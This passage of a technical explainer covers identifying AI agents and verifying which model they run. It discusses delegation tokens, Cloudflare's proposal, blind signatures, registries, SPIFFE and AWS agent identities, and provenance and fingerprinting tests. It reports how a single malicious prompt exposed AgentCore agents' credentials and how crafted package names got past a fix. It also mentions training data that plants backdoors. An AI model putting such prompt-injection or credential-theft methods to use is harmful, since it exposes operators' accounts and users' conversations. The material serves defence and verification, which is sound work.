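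The token exchange standard allows a token to list earlier actors, so the host could see that the price-checking agent works for procurement-7, which works for Larch. But the standard requires the host to base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. The list is therefore useful mainly for tracing what went wrong. If a chain passes through four companies, the list also reveals to the host the names of suppliers that Larch might prefer to keep secret.

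Standards groups are still working on such chains. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, across two working groups and a session on tracing delegation. Flanagan observes that much of this wasn't new, and that AI exposes older, poorly solved problems at greater speed and scale. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, is developing a separate standard that links the person or company an agent represents, the authority it has received, and the particular copy of the agent that is acting.

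Governments face the same gap in their own services. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank, at a webinar in November, rated how well existing infrastructure supports the checks a service has to make. She rated it strong for identifying the person who approves an action through a national ID system, and partial for establishing on whose behalf an agent acts. Larch's order depends on the other two checks. She rated the infrastructure weak for proving that someone may represent a company, and a way to confirm that a specific action lies within the agent's authority was still "to be built".

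Eichholtzer also recommended that a grant of authority record the parties, the limits, the period of validity, whether the agent may act alone or only jointly with someone else, and whether it may delegate further. If a token has no rule on further delegation, the host that receives it has to guess whether the price-checking agent was allowed.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, dated 5 November 2026, proposes Trusted Agent Delegation, a framework for identifying the users behind agents. Cloudflare developed it with Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID iris scans. The proposal is mainly about agents that run on machines other than the user's own. When an agent runs on the user's computer, the website still deals with the user's device and address.

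Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells the post's main example. Ezra, a personal assistant, runs errands for four clients. If one disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which client authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices that one client is using her to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

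Under Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle, an agent that comes between users and sites should not end their business relationship or anyone's security duties (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The framework lets a site choose among four levels of identification, depending on the risk.

| Level | What identifies the user | What a site can do about abuse |
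|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | Block the whole agent |
| Session | An identifier for one session with the agent | End the session, though the user can start another |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Block the user until they open another account |
| Unique | An identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Block the person, however many accounts they open |

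The other parts of the framework are reputation and accountability. A site can build trust in a returning customer even when the agent looks like any other automated program. When a site reports an abusive user, the agent's operator has to act, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it grants operators verified status.

This would have helped with Ezra's clients. But it depends heavily on operators, because the operator supplies the identifier at the session level and often at the account level. A dishonest operator could give a user a new identifier after each complaint, so that one user with 50 complaints would look to the site like 50 users with one complaint each. The site could still notice that the agent as a whole attracts too many complaints, but it would then be back to blocking all of the agent's users.

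Honest operators also have mixed incentives. Cloudflare's Bryan Becker argues that if sites restrict well-behaved agents, users will switch to one that ignores the rules. An operator that bans paying customers because a website reported them would lose users in the same way. Cloudflare can put pressure on operators by withdrawing their verified status, but that status matters to them only as long as many websites rely on it.

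The sponsors have a commercial interest in the design. Cloudflare sells the tools websites use to sort agents, and World ID, which Tools for Humanity says has more than 40 million users, is one of the identifiers at the highest level. Other companies may hesitate to build on the proposal for that reason, even if it is sound. Rijo notes that Cloudflare didn't name the members of the coalition it announced, and Biometric Update reports no timetable for the next steps. Cloudflare customers can already use one part of the proposal, a hashed user ID, to block a single account behind a shared agent.

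Despite its name, Trusted Agent Delegation provides more information about who the user is than about what the user allowed. A host would still need a delegation token to learn that the laboratory approved 256 chips.

### Anonymous proof-of-person tokens

A persistent identifier lets websites hold a user accountable, but it also lets them track the user across sites by comparing records. Anonymous proof-of-person tokens, an approach known as PACT, avoid this by showing that a real person obtained the token without revealing who.

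Such tokens usually rely on a blind signature, in which an issuer signs a number it can't see. The toy RSA key from Larch's signed request can show how this works. The public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. This time the private key belongs to an issuer that has checked that Dana Lim is a real person.

Lim's software picks a token at random, say 2, and a secret factor, say 5. It raises the factor to the power of 3, multiplies by the token and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

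5³ × 2 = 250, which leaves 19.

It sends 19 to the issuer, which signs it:

19⁷ = 893,871,739, which leaves 13.

Lim's software now removes the secret factor. It looks for the number that leaves 13 when multiplied by 5, and finds 29, because 5 × 29 = 145 = 4 × 33 + 13. The signature on her token is therefore 29, and any host can verify it with the public key:

29³ = 24,389, which leaves 2.

The issuer saw only 19 and 13, and the host sees only 2 and 29. With a different secret factor, another token would also have become 19, so the issuer and the host can't identify Lim even if they compare their records. The host keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can use one twice.

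The issuer can make mass abuse harder by limiting each person to, for example, ten tokens a day. But a group that recruits 200 people still gets 2,000 tokens a day, and a host that catches one of them misbehaving can refuse only the token it has already seen, because it can't tell that person's other nine tokens from anyone else's. Trusted Agent Delegation's account level would have let the host block the account, and its unique level would have let it block the person.

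A possible compromise is an identifier that stays the same at one site but differs between sites. A site could then ban a person permanently, but two sites couldn't match their records by comparing identifiers. A banned person would still start with a clean record at every new site.

Whether an anonymous token is enough depends on what the agent is doing. It is enough for reading a price list, where the host mainly wants to limit the volume of requests, but not for ordering 256 chips. Cloudflare seems to want both anonymous and identifying tools. According to Biometric Update, the company also plans to help write MOLE, a protocol for limiting traffic without identifiers for individual users.

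### Registries of agents

A host that receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain may look up the operator in a registry. The registry's value depends on who can add an entry, what they check before adding it and how quickly they remove bad entries.

| Registry | Who adds an entry | What they check | How the entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's directory | Cloudflare, after an application | Secure identification, honest description and conduct | Cloudflare withdraws it |
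| A list in the proposed IETF format | Whoever publishes the list | Whatever the publisher decides to check | The publisher deletes it, and hosts fetch the new list |
| A signed agent card | The operator | Nothing that an outsider has confirmed | The operator removes the card or the key |
| A decentralised identifier | Its holder | Nothing, unless someone else issues a credential for it | The holder deactivates it, if the system allows that |

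Cloudflare's directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. *Agentic Internet*, a German article on the company's approach, reduces the requirements for verified status to two: an operator must identify itself honestly and must not abuse the trust it gains. Since October 2026, Cloudflare has been introducing a system, announced in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, that continuously monitors bots for such abuse. It checks whether verified bots follow robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what crawlers may fetch, and whether they slow down when a site returns an error for too many requests. Neither check would detect an agent that orders chips for a restricted company.

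An agent's absence from the directory is weak evidence of anything. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare requires a minimum volume of traffic and removes inactive entries until their traffic returns. A crawler that fetches millions of pages easily meets the minimum, but Procurement-7, which might place four orders a year, could be legitimate and never qualify.

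A central list also gives its owner power over everyone on it. Indicio, which sells an alternative, argues that the company running such a list sees every transaction it checks and can charge for each one, and that agents can't be verified if the list goes down. Hosts can avoid part of the problem by downloading the list instead of querying it each time, but their copy may be a few hours old when Cloudflare removes someone.

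The proposed IETF registry would let many organisations publish lists of agents in one format. It is one of the three drafts that make up Web Bot Auth, according to the explainer *Web Bot Auth*, and also defines a card describing each signing operator. A bank could publish a list of payment agents it has examined, and a university could publish a list of research crawlers. The shared format makes the lists easy to combine, but an entry is only as reliable as its publisher's checks, so a host would have to decide which publishers to trust.

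Decentralised identifiers remove the publisher. The holder creates an identifier, and anyone can use it to look up the holder's current public keys, for example on the holder's website or in a shared ledger. Larch could then change its keys without changing its identifier or asking a company's permission. But anyone, including a fraudster, could create 1,000 identifiers in a few seconds, so the host has no reason to trust a new one until somebody trustworthy issues a credential for it. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the codes financial firms use to identify companies, is working on one suitable credential, a digitally signed version of those codes. It would help the host connect an identifier to Larch as a company, but not find out who owns Larch.

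The host doesn't need a public registry for a customer it already knows. When Lim opens the account, she can register procurement-7's public key there, with a spending limit and the name of a person to call. The host then accepts only orders signed with the matching private key, so a fraudster can't place an order just by using a lookalike domain.

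## Identifying agents that run inside the cloud

If Larch Analytics runs its agents on the host's machines, the host starts each program itself and can inspect it directly, instead of relying on the signed requests that an outside agent has to send. But the host can tell the agents apart only if each has its own identity, and many customers run all their agents under a single identity.

### Why an account name is too coarse

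Cloud platforms usually grant permissions through roles, which are named sets of permissions that programs in an account can take on while they run. Suppose Larch runs 300 purchasing agents under one role, and one of them rents 64 chips that nobody wanted. The host's log shows that the purchasing role placed the order and may show which machine it came from, but one machine can run dozens of agents. Unless Larch kept its own records, it can't find the agent responsible. To be sure of stopping that agent, Larch has to suspend the role, which stops the other 299 too.

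A shared role also has to include every permission that any of its agents needs, so if one of the 300 agents has to delete old files, all 300 will be able to delete them.

Companies have many programs to distinguish. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities that found 144 for every human identity. In an April SANS survey, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in machine identities, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026).

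### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

The usual remedy is to give each running program a workload identity in the form of a short-lived credential. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for these credentials, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, together with related work at the IETF, as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but SPIFFE doesn't cover what an agent is allowed to do.

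SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. (Its documentation calls the helper an agent, though it has nothing to do with AI.) Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes how the first steps work on machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). If Larch ran SPIRE there, procurement-7 would get its identity like this:

1. The helper asks AWS for the machine's identity document. AWS signs this document, which gives the account, the region, the machine's ID and the disk image it started from.
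2. The SPIRE server verifies the signature and asks AWS for more facts about the machine, such as its role and tags. Each machine can enrol only once, so a thief who copies the document afterwards can't use it to enrol again.
3. procurement-7 asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling. It then asks Kubernetes, the software that starts and manages the programs, which container (packaged program) the process belongs to and which service account it runs under.
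4. The helper compares the answers with entries that Larch's administrators registered in advance. The entry for procurement-7 might require the service account "purchasing" and a particular container digest. Every condition in the entry has to match.
5. procurement-7 receives a certificate or token that the server has signed and that contains the name in the entry. By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its tokens five minutes, and the helper renews the certificates before they expire.

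Larch therefore doesn't have to store a first password inside the program, where a thief might find it.

The result depends on what the entry requires. If an engineer changes the code in the container, the digest changes and the program gets no identity. With an entry that required only the service account, the program would still get one. If the engineer instead edits only the instructions that the agent downloads when it starts, the digest stays the same, so the altered agent still receives procurement-7's identity.

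Forty identical copies would match the same entry and share one name. To tell them apart, Larch has to give each copy something distinct, such as its own service account.

### What the host observes and what the customer declares

Some of the facts behind a workload identity come from the platform's own observation, while others are labels that the customer chose.

| Fact | Where it comes from | What it doesn't establish |
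|---|---|---|
| Account and machine ID | AWS records and signs them | Who is behind the account |
| Container digest | The platform reports which container it started | What the program downloads later, or how it behaves |
| Service account | The platform sees which one the process uses, but the customer decides which programs get it | That the customer gave it to the right program |
| A machine tag such as "purchasing" | The customer writes it, and AWS repeats it | That the machine does any purchasing |
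| The name procurement-7 | The customer registers it | That the program is the agent its users know by that name |

It also matters who runs the server that issues the identities. AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service* introduces a guide for customers who want to run SPIRE themselves on EKS, the company's managed Kubernetes service. Larch's administrators can then register any name for any program. That is fine if Larch only wants to tell its own agents apart. But an outside company that receives one of these certificates has to trust Larch about its contents, because Larch's own server signed it. If the cloud provider issues the identity instead, the outside company gets independent confirmation of the facts that the provider observes.

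A provider's own directory can contain identities both for agents the provider started itself and for agents it may never have seen. Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for building and running agents. According to AWS's *Understanding agent identities*, AWS automatically creates an identity for each agent that a customer deploys on AgentCore's hosting service. Customers can also manually create identities for agents that run elsewhere.

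### The agent identities that AWS previewed

AWS announced IAM for Agents at its annual conference on 1 December 2026. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is AWS's system of roles and permissions. ITPro reports that every agent and sub-agent will get a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Biometric Update reports that the preview can distinguish agents that share a role. The preview supports EKS and AgentCore, but apparently not yet agents on ordinary virtual machines.

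AWS bases each identity on attestation information from the service that runs the program. Biometric Update doesn't list what this information includes. On EKS it probably includes the cluster, the service account and the individual running copy, because an older AWS feature already attaches those to a program's credentials. If it doesn't also include the container digest, Larch could replace the program and keep the identity.

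Customers can use the new identities in access policies and can trace actions to individual programs in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity. After the unwanted order at 03:12, Larch could look up which of its 300 agents was responsible and block only that one.

The agents can also identify themselves to services outside AWS with a token or certificate that follows the SPIFFE standard. Suppose procurement-7 buys a software licence from an outside supplier and presents a token. The supplier checks the signature, recipient and expiry time, as a host does with a delegation token. It then checks whether it has agreed to serve the agent named in the token. Larch and the supplier don't have to share a password.

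AWS already offered something similar for whole roles. According to AWS, programs have been able to exchange their AWS credentials for signed tokens that outside services can verify since November 2025, and administrators can set how long the tokens last and whom they are for, and audit their use in CloudTrail. But these tokens identify a role or user, so a supplier couldn't use them to tell Larch's 300 agents apart.

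KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), published the day after the announcement, found no explanation of how the new identities would relate to existing roles. The identities seem to supplement roles rather than replace them, since one purpose is to tell apart agents that share a role. KBY warns that an agent with a broad role keeps all of that role's permissions, whatever identity it has.

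### Agent identities at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, creates agent identities from blueprints, which are templates for a type of agent. Each agent has its own identity, but the credential belongs to the blueprint. In the setup Microsoft describes for agents on AWS, the program logs in as the blueprint and specifies the agent identity it will use. A blueprint accepts at most 20 credentials from outside issuers, so Microsoft recommends one credential for each cloud and type of agent, not one for each running copy.

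This makes large numbers of agents easier to manage. But Entra seems to rely on the program to specify the right agent, so anyone who stole the blueprint's credential could probably act as any agent made from it. SPIRE's helper identifies the calling program without relying on information the program supplies.

Google provides signed identity tokens to its virtual machines. Agents on the same machine can obtain the same token, so the token, like a shared role, can't be used to tell them apart. Google can issue a separate SPIFFE identity to each agent on Agent Engine, its managed hosting service, and tie the agent's access tokens to its certificate. This is the closest of the three companies' systems to what AWS previewed.

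Microsoft's reference, last updated in April 2026, says that AWS virtual machines still need an intermediary to get tokens that Entra accepts, but AWS's November 2025 feature seems to have removed that need.

### When somebody else has the credential

A credential authenticates whoever holds it, so if a thief copies procurement-7's token, the host identifies the thief as procurement-7. In September and October 2026, researchers published reports describing two ways to obtain such credentials from AgentCore.

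The security company Zenity uses the name AgentCorruption for the flaws it found in AgentCore. SC Media reports that a single malicious prompt could expose an agent's temporary credentials, because AgentCore still used an outdated version of the service that supplies them. The agent's default role let an attacker with those credentials reach other agents in the same account and region, download their source code and read their conversations with users. Zenity says the flaws also let attackers persistently manipulate how agents behaved.

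Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar problem in AgentCore's starter toolkit. The toolkit automatically created roles that gave each agent privileges across the whole account instead of only for the resources it needed.

BeyondTrust, another security company, found flaws in the software kit that developers use to build agents on AgentCore. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a crafted package name could run commands inside the sandbox where agents execute code, and the researchers used this to read credentials. AWS tightened its check on package names, but BeyondTrust got past that too. The sandbox's isolation held throughout, but the credentials were inside it, so an attacker didn't need to break out.

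| Weakness | What it exposed | When AWS fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated credential service | One agent's temporary credentials | By February 2026 |
| Broad default role | Other agents' code, user sessions and conversations | September 2026 |
| First package-name flaw, in versions 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 | Credentials of the role attached to the sandbox | In version 1.6.1 |
| Second package-name flaw, in all versions before 1.18.1 | The same credentials | In version 1.18.1, available by late September 2026 |

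The excessive permissions remained for about nine months after Zenity reported its findings to AWS in December 2025. AWS closed the route Zenity had used to get the credentials about two months after the report, but anyone who found another route could still have used the same broad role during the remaining seven months.

The package-name flaws exposed credentials only if an outsider could influence the package name, the customer ran a vulnerable version, and the customer had given the sandbox credentials by attaching a role to it.

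BeyondTrust also warned that an attacker's activity could look like the application's normal activity in AWS logs. If each agent had its own identity, the logs would at least show which agent's credentials the attacker was using, but Larch would still have to notice that the orders were unusual for that agent.

### Limiting the damage from a stolen credential

Shortening a token's lifetime gives a thief less time to use it. Someone who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. Short lifetimes work well against a thief who finds an old token in a log file, but less well against an automated attack, because an order for 256 chips takes seconds and a thief who still controls the agent can take each new token as it arrives.

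Short lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the issuer. If Larch's 300 agents renewed their tokens every five minutes instead of every hour, they would send 3,600 requests an hour instead of 300. A ten-minute issuer outage would lock out all 300, whereas most agents with one-hour tokens would still have valid ones.

Another defence is to make the credential useless on any other machine. A stolen certificate is harder to use than a stolen token, because whoever presents it must also sign with the matching private key. But SPIRE gives that key to the program, so an intruder who can read the program's memory can copy it. A security chip that never releases the key prevents copying, as does a separate signing service. Google ties tokens to certificates, which gives a token the same protection if the certificate's key can't leave the machine. A simpler alternative is to reject credentials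 that arrive from an unexpected network, which AWS policies can do for virtual machines.

Neither defence helps much while an intruder controls the agent itself, but narrower permissions do, because they limit what the agent can do no matter who instructs it. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes how AWS recommends enforcing them. In its example, sales and finance staff use the same agent. An employee's login token includes their department, which the agent passes to the database. When a salesperson is using the agent, the database blocks requests for payment records, even if a malicious document prompted them. For document collections, the same approach relies on a filter in the application, so AWS recommends separate collections where customers need stricter isolation.

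The IAM Credential Broker, which AWS released as a preview on 29 November 2026, applies the principle to outside services. It stores the long-lived secrets and gives programs short-lived tokens, as @IT's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* explains. An agent that acts for a user gets only that user's permissions. The user approves access once, and the broker renews the tokens without asking again. This is convenient for long jobs, but an attacker who hijacked the agent early might keep the access until the job ended.

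A user's permissions can also be far broader than the task requires. If Dana Lim may spend $500,000, an agent with all her permissions may spend it too, so Larch has to set a separate limit for a task that should cost $5,000. BeyondTrust goes further and advises that code should have no role if it doesn't need to reach AWS.

### Customer, user and model

A workload identity names a program running in a customer's account but doesn't show who owns the account. A restricted company that signed up through a front would receive agent identities as valid as Larch's, so the cloud provider still has to trace each customer's owners.

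The agent's identity also stays the same whether or not the university laboratory asked for the chips. Teleport, which sells access-control software, attaches a signed token identifying the logged-in user to each request an agent makes. The host could learn from this token that the laboratory's purchasing officer was using procurement-7, but it would need a delegation token to know that she had approved 256 chips.

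procurement-7's container may not include a model at all. Many agents send their prompts to a model that runs elsewhere, and others load a model's weights from storage when they start. In either case, Larch can switch to a different model without changing the container digest, and the agent keeps its identity. To detect the switch, the host has to examine the weights themselves or, if it can't get at them, the model's answers.

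## Checking which model is running

Larch says that procurement-7 runs on Alder-70B, an openly published model with 70 billion weights (invented for this example). The host can ask three questions about this claim. Are the files on the machine exactly the weights that Alder's developer published? If they aren't, did somebody make them from Alder-70B? Does the service that answers the agent's prompts use these files?

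If Larch has fine-tuned Alder-70B (trained it a little further) on its own purchasing records, its files derive from the published weights but no longer match them. Larch could also keep an exact copy of the published weights on disk and send the agent's prompts to a cheaper model. The files would then pass every check, even though the agent runs on a different model.

What needs to be checked depends on the reason for checking. A host that approved Alder-70B after testing its safeguards needs to confirm that the exact weights it tested are running, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards. If researchers find a backdoor in Alder-70B, the host also has to find models derived from it. A customer who pays for answers from Alder-70B mainly wants to know which model produces them.

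### What the host can examine

| Setting | What the host can see | How it can check the model |
|---|---|---|
| Open files, as when a customer uploads a model to a hosting service | Every weight and every answer | Digests, signatures, comparison of the weights, provenance tests |
| A private virtual machine | Chip use, network traffic and the amount of storage, but normally not the files | Whatever the customer reports, or test prompts if the customer allows them |
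| A machine with encrypted memory | Even less, because the host's own administrators can't read the memory | A signed statement from the hardware about which weights it loaded |
| An interface only, as when the agent calls a model elsewhere | The text of the answers, sometimes with probabilities | Tests that compare the answers with those of a known copy |

The host of an ordinary virtual machine could often read the customer's disk, but customers rent private machines on the understanding that it won't. The activity it can see from outside is weak evidence of which model is running. If Larch's machine loads 140 GB into its chips, the model could be Alder-70B or any other model with 70 billion 16-bit weights.

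### Digests of the weights

A host that can read the model's files computes the SHA-256 digest of each and compares it with the digest the developer published. Hashing the 140 GB of Alder-70B at 1 GB a second takes 140 seconds, which is short enough for the host to repeat the check whenever it loads the model. If all the digests match, the host has the published weights.

A mismatch is much less informative, because harmless changes alter the digest as thoroughly as a complete replacement does.

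| What somebody did to Alder-70B | Do the original digests still match? | Effect on its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the same weights in another file format | No | None |
| Compressed it from 16 to 8 bits per weight | No | Usually small |
| Fine-tuned all its weights | No | Small or large |
| Added an adapter, a small file of extra weights | Yes | Small or large |
| Replaced it with an unrelated model | No | Large |

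This kind of compression, called quantization, rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits to store. A weight of 0.1234 might become 0.12. Nearly every number in the file changes, and the file shrinks to about 70 GB, but the model still answers most questions as before.

An adapter adds weights that change how a model behaves but leaves the original files intact, so those files still pass the digest check. The host therefore has to compute the digest of every file the program loads, not only the largest ones, and even then the check doesn't cover the agent's instructions.

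Digests work well for enforcing a list of approved models but badly for enforcing a list of banned ones. An operator could get a banned model with 70 billion weights past the host by changing one weight slightly, because that changes the digest.

### Signatures and training records

The host also needs to know that the published digests came from the developer. An intruder who can replace the weights on a download site can probably replace the digests next to them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, therefore has a specification for signing models. It works roughly like this:

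1. The developer's software computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file that travels with the model.
4. The host verifies the signature, computes the digests again, and checks that nobody has changed, removed or added a file.

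Because one signature covers the whole list, an attacker can't combine genuine weights from one version with the genuine configuration of another.

Developers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new key to that account. The developer's software signs the manifest and deletes the key, which leaves no long-lived key to steal. A public log records the signature, so the host can later confirm that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. Someone who takes over the account can still sign, but the developer can find the unexpected signature in the log.

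The host must specify whose signature it expects, because a fraudster can log in with his own account and produce a valid signature on a tampered copy of Alder-70B. A signature also doesn't show who trained the model or on what data. Larch could download Alder-70B, rename it Larch-70B and sign it, and the signature would show only that Larch signed the files.

Training records can fill part of that gap. Software developers already use build records, which list the inputs and the process that produced a program. A similar record for a model could contain digests of the base model, the training data and code, and the finished weights. If Larch fine-tuned Alder-70B, such a record would directly link the new model's digest to Alder-70B's and show that one was derived from the other.

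How far the host can rely on the record depends on who wrote it. If Larch wrote it on its own machines, the host has only Larch's description. If a cloud platform ran the training and signed the record, the platform can confirm which files went in and came out, but not what they contain. For example, it can record the digest of a training file without knowing that 200 of the documents inside it plant a backdoor.

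### Testing whether one model derives from another

Many models come without a reliable record of their origin, so the host has to look for signs of which model it came from in the model itself. If the host has both models' weights, it can compare them directly. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, while models trained independently start from different random numbers, so their weights differ.

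If the host can't read the weights, it can compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. Their test needs only text from each model:

1. The tester picks random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because most models would continue it with "be".
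2. It sends each prompt to the suspect and to the possible parent, and records how often their next tokens (words or parts of words) agree.
3. It measures in the same way how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which resemble the possible parent but aren't ancestors of the suspect.
4. It reports a derivation only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

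Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The collections held more than 600 models, none with more than four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the real derivations, and 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real. Many of the missed derivations would have been missed even with more prompts, because in 7% of cases in one collection and 11% in the other, some other model agreed with the suspect more often than its true parent did.

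### Choosing the baseline

Suppose that unrelated models agree on 50% of 1,000 independent prompts, and that the suspect agrees with Alder-70B on 65%. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0158

(0.65 − 0.50) ÷ 0.0158 = 9.5

A gap of 9.5 standard errors would practically never arise by chance. This calculation assumes the 50% is known exactly. If the host had estimated it by testing one control model on 1,000 prompts, chance would affect both figures and the gap would be about 6.8 standard errors, which is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

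But the calculation rules out only chance. Suppose Alder-70B and the suspect both specialise in writing code, and the host took its 50% from general chat models. Unrelated coding models might agree on 64% of prompts because their developers trained them on much the same public code. The suspect's 65% is only 0.7 standard errors above that, which is unremarkable.

Adding prompts makes this mistake more convincing. With 10,000 prompts, the same gap from the wrong baseline would be 30 standard errors. Nikolić and colleagues found that their test produced more false positives as they added prompts, because it began to detect similarities between models with no common ancestor. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, just 55% of the reported derivations were real in one collection, and fewer than 10% were real in the other, which included medical and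 coding models.

A baseline can also be too high. If one of the controls is also secretly derived from Alder-70B, its outputs may match the suspect's about as often as Alder-70B's do, and the test will miss a real derivation.

The prompts also have to be independent. If the host wrote 100 prompts and made ten slight variations of each, two models that agreed on one variation would probably agree on the other nine. The 1,000 variations would provide little more evidence than 100 independent prompts, for which the gap is only three standard errors.

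### Fingerprints

Carefully chosen prompts can replace thousands of random ones. A fingerprint is a set of prompts and answers that models derived from a given model tend to reproduce and other models don't. Developers can plant a fingerprint before release, for example by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, but planting doesn't help identify models released without one.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for fingerprints that models already have. It uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong, because good models share correct answers even when they are unrelated. The method selects 40 questions from 3,000. On each, the original model clearly prefers the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake.

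In one example, a chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original model to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so for 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the counts were 32 and 21, which makes the two models much harder to tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, many of which had been fine-tuned, merged, compressed or distilled. At a setting that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs (about seven of the 672), it correctly linked 87.8% of related pairs (86 of the 98). That rate is an average over all these kinds of modification, so a host may see a different rate for each.

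They also ran earlier tests on the same pairs. Each score below is the chance that a test ranks a random related pair above a random unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Suspects queried in their usual format | All models queried with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| The 2025 test by Nikolić and colleagues | 0.556 | 0.988 |

The older test failed in the first column because of a formatting mismatch. Chat models are designed to receive each message inside a template of extra text, and the test compared originals without the template to suspects with it. The test still works well if the host can send every model the same plain text, but it is a poor choice for a chat service that adds its own template.

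Fingerprinting also depends on what the suspect model reveals. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) covers models that disclose the probability of each token and models that return only text. Its method scored 0.516 in the text-only comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method.

Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested operators who try to hide a model's origin. Zhang and colleagues took most of their questions from one public exam, so an operator who knew this could train a model to answer that exam differently. Zhang and colleagues advise against accusing anyone based on a score alone. A high score would be a good reason for the host to ask Larch for its training records.

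### Testing the service that answers

If the host can reach a model only through an interface, the simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but this test is easy to defeat. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a hidden instruction saying they were Meta's Llama, and the models identified themselves correctly much less often. Even without such an instruction, models could usually name only their family and developer. Questions about size or compression succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts.

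Comparing individual answers with those of a trusted copy doesn't work either, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues turned off this randomness and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the models. The outputs still never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

The host therefore has to compare many answers at once. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model. They then count the positions where two answers have the same character or token. If one model produced both sets, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers from the same set.

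Suppose that two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match in 14, and one answer from each matches in 10. The distance between the two sets is:

12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6

To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the host mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates the distance again. If only three of 1,000 such shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

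Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. The median detection rate was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Some of the 11 differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Each test cost less than $1. The researchers disclose that one of them co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services all passed.

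A model can fail this test even if the provider hasn't swapped it for another. The provider may have compressed the model, added a watermark to its answers or introduced a software bug. Fine-tuning can also cause a failure. The test detected it more than half the time after a single round of training on 1,000 samples, even when the samples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A fine-tuned copy of Alder-70B should therefore fail this test but pass a provenance test, which checks for features that fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

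Newer tests use simpler questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines relays, companies that resell access to many developers' models. A relay has a motive to substitute a cheaper model, since the models studied cost between $0.15 and $20 per million tokens of output. The test prompts a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some "random" numbers more often than others, and the most common picks vary from model to model.

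The test sends five such questions 50 times each. It compares how often each option appears in the replies with how often it appears in 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Its false-alarm rate is set at about 5%, so a host that tested 1,000 honest services would wrongly flag around 50. The host should therefore repeat the test before accusing anyone.

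The relay's settings can also lead to a false accusation that the model was replaced. Some models failed the test when Miao and colleagues changed only settings such as the hidden instructions.

### When the difference is small

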